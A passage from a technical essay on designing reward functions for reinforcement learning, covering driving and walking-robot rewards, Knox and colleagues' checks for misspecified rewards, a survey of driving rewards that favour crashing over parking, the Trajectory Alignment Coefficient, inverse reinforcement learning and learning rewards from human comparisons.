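| Leaving the road | −0 to −3 |
| Each breach of a comfort limit | −0 to −0.1 |
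| Pointing along the lane | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Keeping to the lane centre | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Reversing | −0.00025 to −0.0075 |

Two more terms have fixed weights: a small reward for moving forwards and a tiny penalty for time. The ranges are wide enough to put reckless and timid drivers on the same road, so the policy trains with both.

GIGAFLOW and CaRL both score well on driving benchmarks. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) lists GIGAFLOW's scores on three older CARLA benchmarks as 93, 99 and 92. These are not comparable with CaRL's 64, which comes from a harder version with faster traffic. The two can be compared on nuPlan, where GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 and the additive version of CaRL scored 93.1. Jaeger and colleagues note that GIGAFLOW used a trillion steps and CaRL a billion, though the total computing was similar because GIGAFLOW's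 simulator is so fast.

Other groups have since adopted the method. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses the same kind of sum with random weights, then fixes the weights to a "careful-driver" setting for use. Someone still has to decide which weights count as careful, and raising the penalties does not necessarily reduce collisions. Distelzweig and colleagues made an aggressive, a normal and a cautious driver out of one policy, and the cautious one collided slightly more often than the normal one. They think its hesitation in dense traffic provoked collisions.

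Learning a family of policies can also make each one worse. In a test reported in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), a policy given three GIGAFLOW-style weights had a goal score of 94.7%, compared with 99.3% for an ordinary self-play policy.

Sisask and colleagues built a similar system for Tartu, Estonia, with much smaller networks, and scored between 17 and 30 on the same three CARLA benchmarks. Part of the gap came from the reward. They did not penalize crossing a stop line, because most of the stop lines on their map are really yield lines. Their cars therefore stopped only when another vehicle was coming, which CARLA counts as a violation. The penalty for running a red light applied only if the car touched a line across its own lane, and in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had avoided the line by driving through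 the oncoming lane. Most of the others arose because CARLA and the training simulator use different criteria for when a car has run a red light.

### The same network on a simple and a complex reward

Distelzweig and colleagues compared the two styles more directly than CaRL and GIGAFLOW allow. They trained the same network twice by self-play, once with a simple reward and once with a complex one, for 100 billion steps each time. The simple reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The complex reward had nearly all of GIGAFLOW's terms, with fixed weights. They then counted the collisions each policy caused in 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings.

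The policy trained with the simple reward had almost no collisions when the other cars were also driven by a self-play policy. When the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, the collision rate was about ten times as high, and more training did not steadily reduce it. The complex reward produced the same pattern with a larger gap. With both rewards, the policy learned to drive among cars that behaved like it but not among cars that behaved differently.

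So the comparison doesn't show which reward is better, and it addresses a different question from Jaeger and colleagues' experiment, which tested whether training works at all with large mini-batches. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of terms, because the collision penalties differ. The basic penalty was 0.5 in the simple reward and 3 in the complex one, and the speed-dependent part adds 1 to each for a crash at 10 m/s. If parking earns 0 and arriving earns 1, then, ignoring discounting and the smaller terms, driving scores better than parking when the chance of arriving is above 1.5/2.5 = 60% under the simple reward and 4/5 = 80% under the complex one. A trip with a one in six chance of a crash would therefore score better than parking under both rewards, while a trip with a one in three chance would do so only under the simple one.

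The simple reward made the ride less comfortable. On nuPlan, a self-play policy trained on it scored 39 out of 100 for comfort, compared with 95 for a rule-based planner.

### A reward for walking

For legged robots, long sums are standard and work well. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot by running thousands of simulated copies at once. It learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in twenty. An operator or a planning program tells the robot how fast to go and how fast to turn, and the reward measures how well it obeys. The default weights in their published code are:

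| Term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the commanded speed and direction | 1 | go where the command says |
| Match to the commanded turning rate | 0.5 | turn as the command says |
| Vertical speed, squared | −2 | prevent bouncing |
| Roll and pitch rates, squared | −0.05 | keep the body steady |
| Joint torques, squared | −0.00001 | save energy and spare the motors |
| Joint accelerations, squared | −0.00000025 | prevent shaking |
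| Change in action since the last step, squared | −0.01 | prevent jerky commands |
| Each contact by a thigh or shin | −1 | walk on the feet |
| Time each foot spends in the air beyond half a second | 1 | take longer steps |

The reward for matching the commanded speed is exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the error in metres per second. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0.78 for an error of 0.25, 0.37 for 0.5 and 0.02 for 1. The exponential keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a robot that stumbles badly for a moment doesn't receive a penalty that outweighs everything else. But the curve is almost flat for large errors, so a robot that stands still when told to run at 2 m/s gets almost no reward, and a slow first step barely increases it.

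Some weights look negligible only because of their units. If each of the robot's 12 joints exerts 40 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 19,200 and the torque penalty is 0.19, about a fifth of the reward for perfect speed. A robot with stronger motors would need a different weight.

The code doesn't penalize falling over, except by ending the episode. An untrained robot thrashes about, so its penalties may exceed its reward at every step. It would then do best to fall immediately, like the car in the earlier example that crashes to escape its time penalty. The code prevents this by replacing any negative total with zero, so the robot no longer gains by falling. But when the total is negative, the robot gets no information about which of its movements are worse.

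A humanoid needs more terms, because it falls more easily and has arms that contribute little to its speed. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's open-source framework for training robots in simulation, includes a reward for the Unitree H1, a humanoid about as tall as a person. The two matching terms have a weight of 1 each, and a fall has a weight of −200. The program multiplies every weight by the step length of 0.02 seconds, so a fall subtracts 4 from the reward, which is what two seconds of perfect walking earns. Other terms penalise leaning, sliding the feet, and moving the hips, arms or torso away from their normal posture. Without the posture terms, a policy could swing the robot's arms wildly and lose almost no reward.

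Humanoids may not need so many reward terms. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of humanoid on a single graphics card with a deliberately short list of terms.

### Success as the reward for manipulation

Rewards for success alone are more common for robots that handle objects, particularly when they train on real hardware. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained real robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory module into a circuit board. The reward was 1 when a trained image classifier detected success and 0 otherwise. People supplied demonstrations and took control when the arm went wrong, so it reached the goal often enough to learn. Success rates were close to 100% after one to two and a half hours of training per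 task.

A reward for success suits manipulation tasks because success is easier to recognise than progress. A plug is either in its socket or not, but there is no obvious score for a plug that touches the rim at an angle. The best next move might be to pull back, which increases the distance to the socket. A distance-based reward would also require the exact position of every object, which is easy to get in a simulator but difficult with cameras.

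Simulated tasks use sums with more terms for this reason. In *Isaac Lab*'s cube-lifting task, the arm receives up to 1 for keeping its hand near the cube, 15 while the cube is off the table, and up to 21 more for bringing it to the target. An arm that only holds its hand over the cube therefore receives a small fraction of the available reward.

### Why long sums work for walking and cause trouble in driving

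The main term in a walking reward directly measures how well the robot performs the task at every time step. If the command is 1 m/s, standing still earns 0.02 of a possible 1, and the robot gets this feedback within a fraction of a second. The remaining terms mostly affect which gait the robot uses to follow the command, so a somewhat wrong torque weight changes the gait slightly.

In Roach's reward, the main term measures agreement with a rule-based planner, and a stationary car at a red light earns the maximum. The smaller terms can then determine whether the car drives at all, as they did with the larger mini-batches. The weights in a driving reward determine how one person's time is traded against another person's safety, not just the car's driving style, and a mistake in them may not be visible in ordinary driving.

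Mistakes in the reward are also easier to find and fix for walking robots than for cars. A designer can watch a robot hop or drag a foot, change a reward weight and train a new policy in twenty minutes. CaRL's final training run took a week, and watching a few trips would not show whether a car crashes once in 5,000 km or once in 500,000 km.

GIGAFLOW and the nuPlan version of CaRL show that an additive reward can produce good driving, so the number of terms can't be the whole explanation. How much of the problem the reward has to cover matters more. Someone else tells the walking robot where to go and how fast, and has already decided whether it should hurry past a child or wait. A driving policy makes those decisions itself, so its reward has to cover them. A walking robot that had to find its own way through a crowded station would need a reward that covered them too.

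## Checking a reward function before training

A reward function ranks trajectories before anyone has trained a policy on it, so a designer can find some of its mistakes by hand. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for doing this. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is a warning to look more closely.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Failure means |
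|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward contains hints about how to behave, with no guarantee that they are harmless | flaw |
| 2. Order of outcomes | People agree that one trajectory is better, but the other has the higher return | flaw |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The indifference point allows more risk than people would accept | flaw |
| 4. Loopholes | Trained policies have a bad habit that raises their return | flaw |
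| 5. Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no reward term | warning |
| 6. Redundant outcomes | Two terms measure the same thing | warning |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent performed well | warning |
| 8. Incomplete description | The designer has not written down the reward, discount factor, step length and rule for ending an episode | warning |

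The designer can first ask whether each reward term measures an outcome or a way of achieving one. This checks for shaping, missing outcomes and double counting. The designer can then compute the returns of a few imagined trajectories to check the ranking of outcomes and the risk tolerance that the reward function implies.

Only the search for loopholes normally needs a trained policy. If the policy does something undesirable, the designer estimates the return of that trajectory and of the same trajectory without the undesirable part. If the worse trajectory has the higher return, there is probably a loophole. The delivery robot's reward function fails this check because stepping back and forth had a higher return than reaching the goal. A designer who thought of that trajectory in advance could find the loophole without training a policy.

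Treating every failure of the shaping check as a flaw seems too strict. A hint that isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy may still do so in a particular environment, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which terms are hints is subjective. A reward function that ranks outcomes in the wrong order is harder to excuse.

### Comparing a crash with staying parked

Knox knows of no more powerful way to find a misspecified reward function than checking whether it ranks outcomes correctly. The designer picks two trajectories, one of which everyone would agree is better, computes the return of each, and checks that the better one scores higher.

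Suppose a car gets +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. If it drives for four steps and then crashes, its return is 4 − 1 = 3. If it stays parked, its return is 0. Almost everyone would rather the car stay parked than drive and crash, but this reward function ranks the crash higher.

Raising the crash penalty to 5 puts these two trajectories in the right order, at −1 and 0. But on a real trip the car earns many more progress rewards before it crashes. If the car takes 300 steps to get halfway, the penalty for crashing there has to be more than 300. The imagined trip should therefore be as long as the trips the car will make.

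Ranking one pair of outcomes correctly is only weak evidence that a reward function is right. With a penalty of 301, the crash halfway has a return of −1, which is correctly below parking. A completed trip of 600 steps earns 600. By the indifference-point formula, driving then ranks above parking as long as more than one trip in 601 succeeds, so the reward function fails the check on risk by a huge margin even though it passes the check on order.

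Other pairs expose other mistakes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* repeats an example from Knox and colleagues that compares waiting behind an obstacle in the road with driving into it. One published reward in their survey, for a car at a roundabout, subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, which ends the episode. If a broken-down lorry blocks the road for the last 40 seconds of the episode, waiting behind it reduces the return by 40, while hitting it straight away reduces the return by only about 10.

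Such calculations are easier when the return has a plain meaning. In the grid, the return is minus the time taken. In a game that gives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. Knox recommends aiming for rewards of this kind. A return that sums speed, steering and lane terms has no such meaning, so a designer is less likely to notice an absurd figure.

### A survey of 19 driving papers

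Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from 2017 to 2020. They included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and some from respected venues on driving. They arbitrarily chose ten to examine closely and wrote to their authors for missing details.

Of the 19 papers reviewed, 13 almost certainly used reward shaping, and another two arguably did. Some of the shaping rewards encouraged overtaking or steering straight ahead, and one penalised having the turn signal on. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers examined closely, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. Only three reported the return of their trained policies. Without the return, a reader can't tell whether a car crashed often because it had learned badly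 or because the reward favoured crashing.

Nine of the ten papers allowed a comparison between crashing and staying parked. In the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible. Seven of the nine reward functions ranked a crash halfway along the route above staying parked. The table shows four of those seven, followed by the two that correctly ranked staying parked higher.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
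|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original agent | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, for city driving | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout driving | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway driving | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| LeTS-Drive, for driving through crowds | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The LeTS-Drive figure for a crash is given here as −2,342, although Knox and colleagues print −515.71. Their printed figure appears to be a mistake, because it leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed, and the indifference point they report matches −2,342.

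CIRL's figure shows how a penalty that looks large can have little effect on the return. The reward at each step is the car's speed in km/h, so driving half a kilometre at 60 km/h earns 18,000. Hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian subtracts 100. Overlapping the opposite lane subtracts 100 at every step, or 1,000 per second. A half-kilometre drive at that speed with one collision and one second in the opposite lane therefore has a return of 18,000 − 100 − 1,000 = 16,900. The two penalties look equal in the list of terms, but one second in the opposite lane subtracts ten times as much as hitting a pedestrian.

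Knox and colleagues had to make assumptions to get these numbers, such as a 1 km route where a paper gave no length. They also ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it. Discounting would generally make the crash even more favourable, because the penalty comes after the rewards for progress.

The two reward functions with the right order still allowed far too much risk. LeTS-Drive's ranks driving above parking if the car covers more than about 1 km per collision, and the intersection reward does so if it covers more than 0.11 km. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported collisions in the United States. They estimated the rate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying that age group's rate by 37. Even LeTS-Drive's reward ranks driving above parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as that driver. The other seven rank the crash above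 parking, so all nine allow more frequent crashes than the estimate for the drunk driver. One of the nine was for a racing video game, though, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be judged by real-world standards.

These distances look especially bad because the routes were short, about 40 metres for LeTS-Drive and 20 metres for the intersection. But both rewards are still poor when measured in trips, with indifference points of about 25 successful trips per crash for LeTS-Drive and five for the intersection.

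The results for these two also depend on what "parked" means. Knox and colleagues assumed that the parked car collects time penalties until the episode runs out, which gives LeTS-Drive's −120. If a car that never sets out gets 0 instead, LeTS-Drive's reward ranks parking above a perfect trip, which returns −31. This choice doesn't affect the first four rows of the table, where the crash has a positive return and beats parking either way.

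Only one of the ten papers, CIRL, fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode. A complete description lets other people check a reward, though CIRL shows that it doesn't guarantee a good one. For the motorway reward, even the first author did not know how long a step lasted in simulated time, so Knox and colleagues had to assume 30 steps per second.

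### Later evidence

The problem persists several years after the survey. Under CaRL's reward, published in 2025, crashing halfway through a trip also ranks above never setting out.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found other gaps by sorting reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Nine of the papers it covers leave out comfort entirely. Twelve use a fixed collision penalty, so a low-speed bump gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. This also fails the check on order, since everyone would rank the bump as the better outcome. The review calls for a framework for validating rewards.

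The review and the eight checks give conflicting advice about near misses. The review recommends adding a penalty when the time to a possible collision becomes short, because a collision penalty alone scores a near miss the same as a safe drive. Knox and colleagues count rewards for keeping a distance from other cars as shaping. Their view seems right for the true reward if collisions are the only concern, because a policy with many near misses will also have more collisions and so a lower expected return. But a near miss may frighten a passenger, which is an outcome in its own right. A designer who includes the penalty for that reason should set its size by how much passengers mind near misses, not by how much the penalty helps training.

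### Whether large penalties teach the car not to move

The obvious objection to the check on risk is that a penalty large enough to pass it may teach a beginner to stay parked.

Suppose arriving earns 10 and parking earns 0. If the agent crashes on half its trips, driving beats parking only when the crash penalty is below 10. If it crashes on one trip in 100, the limit is 990, and at one in 50,000 it is about 500,000. A penalty small enough to keep a beginner driving is therefore far too small once the agent drives competently.

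Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty should not be fitted to the agent, because the right size would change every time the agent improved, while the definition of the task should stay the same. They suggest starting from a good policy or temporarily using a smaller penalty, both of which leave the true reward unchanged.

The reply convincingly explains what the reward function should specify, but it doesn't show that training will work. Knox and colleagues list this as future work, asking for experiments in which an agent learns from a reward that passes the first three checks. CaRL's success with a small penalty doesn't establish how large the penalty should be, because its benchmark also gives credit for the part of a trip before a crash.

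### Measuring how far a reward function is from right

The checks can show that two candidate rewards are both flawed without showing which is better. Distance measures such as EPIC (Gleave et al., 2021) and STARC (Skalse, Farnik et al., 2024) can be used without training a policy to calculate how much two reward functions differ. EPIC ignores differences that come only from potential-based shaping.

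A measure of how close two rewards are can help a designer judge a candidate only if the other reward is the true one, as Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. In a game with a known score, a researcher can treat the score as the true reward and measure how closely a learned reward reproduces it. In driving there are only candidates. CARLA's and CIRL's rewards both rank a crash above parking, so finding that they were close together would not show that either is right.

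Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the true reward with a person's judgments. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward function's ranking of trajectories matches an expert's. The expert compares pairs of trajectories, and the designer computes the returns for the same pairs. The score is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

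where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that are tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y those tied only in the expert's. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

With 8 agreements, 2 disagreements and no ties, the score is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If the reward function instead agrees on 7 pairs, disagrees on 1 and gives equal returns for the other 2, the score is 6/√(10 × 8), or about 0.67.

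In tasks that never end, neither potential-based shaping nor multiplying all rewards by a positive number affects the score, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

The expert can also rank gambles. In Knox's earlier example, the reward is 10 for arriving, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. Adding a policy that crashes on one trip in ten makes four options, which form six pairs. The reward function disagrees with a sensible person on only one pair, because it ranks the risky policy above parking, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

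A high score can also mislead. If the crash penalty in this example is 100, the risky policy has an expected return of −1, the reward function agrees with the expert on all six pairs, and the score is a perfect 1. But the reward function still ranks driving above parking whenever fewer than one trip in 11 ends in a crash. The score covers only the pairs the expert has judged, and it gives a disagreement about a fatal crash the same weight as one about a slightly rough ride.

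The choice of trajectories therefore matters, and Muslimani and colleagues suggest using varied ones, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In a small grid world, scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200. An expert may thus need to judge only a few trajectories, although driving on real roads may require more because it involves many more kinds of situation.

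### Two small user studies

For their 2025 paper, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions. The task was a 4 × 4 version of the world with food and water that Singh and colleagues used. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and had to pick the reward function that fitted it better. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and the ranking, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient.

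The study gave the coefficient an advantage it would not have in driving. The "expert" ranking came from the task metric, the number of steps without hunger, and the researchers judged the trained policies by the same metric. The result shows that people can use the coefficient when the ranking behind it is right. Producing such a ranking also takes time, which the study didn't count.

The 2026 study by Muslimani and colleagues was closer to real design work. Another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for *Lunar Lander*, a simulated task of landing a craft between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, 15 of which participants could watch. All participants saw the returns that their current weights gave to the clips, and six also saw the coefficient.

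The researchers then trained agents on each person's final weights and measured how often they landed on the pad.

| | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|
| Average landing success | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Each participant's result | 0, 0.17, 0.60, 0.99, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.99 |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 44 | 50 |

The difference in landing success was statistically significant (one-sided test, p = 0.042), but the result depends on very few people. If one more of the five participants without the score had reached 0.99, their average would have doubled to 0.40 and the difference would no longer have been significant on the same test. The numbers of adjustments ranged from 5 to 89, so the gap between 44 and 50 is almost no evidence of a real difference. The score also didn't make the work quick, so Muslimani and colleagues then had a program learn the weights.

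The individual results suggest that the coefficient is better at identifying bad rewards than at confirming good ones. The three reward functions that scored below 0.5 all produced agents that never landed on the pad. Of the four that scored between 0.6 and 0.7, two produced agents that landed almost every time and two produced agents that never landed.

One participant gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This reward had a fairly high coefficient of 0.73, but agents trained on it reached the pad in only 17% of attempts. The reward is the same for landing on the pad and landing elsewhere, which may explain part of the failure. It also gives an untrained agent nothing to learn from until it happens to land safely, and comparing returns on finished trajectories can't reveal that problem.

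## Learning the reward from demonstrations and comparisons

Setting reward weights by hand was slow and often failed in the *Lunar Lander* study by Muslimani and colleagues. A program can instead fit a reward function to demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing the task, or to comparisons, in which people choose the better of two attempts.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with demonstrations and searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is good, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for a good policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that a learned reward may carry over to other robots that do similar work. Copied joint movements, by contrast, would be of little use to a robot with a different arm.

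The approach suits driving because the way people drive already reflects how they trade off speed, comfort, safety and social norms, as the review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points out. Recordings of traffic are also easy to collect, whereas *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) describes finding a reward function for human driving as time-consuming and tedious.

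The difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a return of zero, so any behaviour is optimal, including whatever the demonstrator did. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by asking how probable each reward function makes the demonstrations. They describe a route by its feature counts f, such as the miles it covers on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind, and its return is the weighted sum θ·f. The probability that a driver takes a route is

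P(route) = exp(θ·f(route)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all the available routes. Routes with equal returns are equally likely, and the probability rises exponentially with the return. The program looks for the weights θ that maximise the log-likelihood of the routes people took:

L(θ) = Σ log P(demonstrated route)

The gradient of L is the difference between two averages, so each update with step size η is

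θ ← θ + η × (average features in the demonstrations − average features under the model)

If drivers make fewer turns than the model predicts, the weight on turns goes down. The updates stop when the two averages match.

Suppose a driver has two routes to work and takes the main road on 8 days out of 10. The only features are travel time in minutes and the number of turns.

| Route | Minutes | Turns | Share of trips |
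|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 22 | 2 | 80% |
| Back streets | 20 | 6 | 20% |

The driver averages 21.6 minutes and 2.8 turns. With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of 50%, for an average of 21 minutes and 4 turns. The driver's averages differ from the model's by +0.6 minutes and −1.2 turns, so with η = 0.1 the weights become 0.06 per minute and −0.12 per turn. The main road now has a return of 1.08 and the back streets 0.48, which raises the probability of the main road to 65%. Further updates raise it to 80%, with weights of about 0.14 and −0.28.

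The zero reward no longer fits as well as the others. It gives the driver's ten choices a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, compared with 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.007, for the fitted weights. But the fitted weight on minutes is positive, as if the driver enjoyed longer trips. Weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.4 per turn fit equally well and are more plausible, since they describe a driver who dislikes both and would accept four extra minutes to avoid a turn. Both sets fit because choices between two routes determine only the difference between the routes' returns. If a third route had 2 turns and took 30 minutes, the fitted weights would rank it above the main road and the more plausible weights would rank it below. The program needs trips with other combinations of time and turns to distinguish the two sets of weights.

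The name "maximum entropy" refers to a different ambiguity, which is that many probability distributions over routes have the same average features. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most evenly spread one, which adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages. The formula above gives this distribution. An alternative model, which applies a similar formula separately at each junction, can favour a route just because of where the roads divide. If three equally good routes lead to the destination and two share their first road, that model gives those two a probability of 25% each and the other 50%, while the maximum-entropy model gives all three the same probability.

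Ziebart and colleagues fitted weights on 22 road features to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for the fastest route by expected travel time. The predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route.

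The learned reward predicts taxi drivers' behaviour better than travel time does, but it may not measure good driving. If the drivers tend to speed, a reward fitted to their behaviour will favour speeding. Competent drivers also rarely crash, so any sufficiently large crash penalty fits their recordings about equally well.

The designer must still choose the features, as Knox and colleagues point out in their work on driving, so any outcome the features omit is also missing from the learned reward. A neural network can avoid this by learning the reward from raw observations. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains one network to distinguish demonstrated steps from the current policy's steps. The policy, a second network, earns more reward for steps that look like demonstrations, and the two networks improve in turn. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* uses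 this method to predict human drivers' behavior, and adds random noise to the demonstrated actions so that they are less sharply separated from the policy's.

### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate. It would be hard to show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip by controlling its joints, but easy to say which of two attempts looks more like one. The standard method for such tasks comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who extended earlier work on simpler problems to neural networks. It has four steps:

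1. The agent acts, and the program takes clips of one to two seconds from its trajectories.
2. A person watches two clips and chooses the better one, or says that they are equally good. The program discards pairs that the person cannot compare.
3. The program fits a reward model to all the answers collected so far.
4. The agent trains on the predicted rewards, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

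The reward model is a neural network that gives a number for each step. Let G(A) and G(B) be the sums of these numbers over two clips. The Bradley–Terry formula turns them into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A over B) = exp(G(A)) / (exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B)))

If the sums are 3 and 2, the probability is 73%. Only the difference matters, so sums of 103 and 102 give the same result. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings determining the chance that one beats the other.

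The program trains the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability the network gave to the person's answer. In this example the loss is 0.31 if the person prefers A and 1.31 if the person prefers B. Training on an answer for B raises the predicted rewards for the steps in B and lowers those for the steps in A.

A person's choice between clips doesn't show which step made one better than the other. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore asks people to give a reason for each choice, and trains a model to predict both the reason and the reward.

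Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, averaged their predictions, and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This way of choosing pairs was rough, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

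In eight simulated robotics tasks, the agents performed nearly as well with 700 comparisons per task as those trained on the true reward. Answers from people were usually slightly less useful than simulated answers based on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but failed to get past the first level of another. The one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. In a driving game, about 1,300 comparisons taught a car to stay level with the traffic, although changes in the background confused it.

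On a task with a four-legged robot, people's answers worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. This instruction acted as reward shaping. A learned reward, like a hand-written one, can therefore mix outcomes with hints about how to achieve them.

Collecting all the answers at the start of training worked poorly, because the agent later reached situations that the early clips did not cover. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the ball in play almost endlessly.

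The method later became a standard way to train large language models. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes this as arguably the method's most impactful application.

### Whether people judge by summed reward

The Bradley–Terry formula, used this way, assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. For example, in the earlier grid with a reward of −1 per step, suppose two clips start with a robot 5 cells from its goal. In one clip the robot takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a sum of −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time, but nearly everyone would choose the clip in which the robot approaches the goal.

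Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the highest return the agent can get from a state. For the robot, V is minus the distance to the goal. Moving towards the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and moving away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting minus the regret into the formula in place of the sum gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the first clip.

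The difference can affect safety. In another of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, so its rewards sum to zero. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape and gets a small penalty. The summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the first clip.

Comparisons based on summed reward also leave a constant undetermined. Adding the same number to every reward changes the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted answers stay the same. In the grid, a program could therefore learn +1 per step instead of −1, which rewards delay. This problem did not arise in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, because they removed every rule that ended episodes early. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of answers based on regret always identifies a reward function with the right optimal policies,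 whereas answers based on summed reward may not.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people. Fifty people learned the rules of a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards described as dollars, and then supplied 1,812 usable comparisons. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people gave, so the regret model was better but neither predicted individual answers well. Both models produced near-optimal policies with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with fewer. The researchers had collected part of the data solely to improve the summed-reward model, and without that part, its policies did worse than moving at random.

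The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is less likely when they know little about the task. It is also harder to compute, because V changes whenever the reward model changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler, and studies how to influence people so that their answers fit the chosen model.

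Using the wrong model of how people answer isn't always disastrous. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer by regret but the program assumes they answer by summed reward. The network then tends to learn how much worse each action is than the best one. This is the reward an ideal potential function would produce, so it can make learning easy. But this reward describes how to act in one environment, and may mislead an agent if the roads or the other drivers change.

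### Why comparisons of outcomes cannot set a crash penalty

Comparing single outcomes reveals little about how much risk is acceptable. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. On average, the risky action is better if the win is worth 11 and worse if it is worth 9. A person who always prefers the higher reward ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases.

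Driving has the same structure, with arrival, parking and a crash as the three outcomes. The program can in principle estimate the size of a penalty from how often people choose the worse clip. But if arriving earns 10 and crashing earns −10, the formula already gives a person only about a two in a billion chance of preferring the crash, so no realistic number of answers could distinguish a penalty of 50 from one of 500,000. A designer who wants to learn the acceptable collision rate has to ask about risks directly, for example by having people compare two taxi services with different numbers of cancellations and crashes.

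### Noisy labels and the Soft-TAC loss

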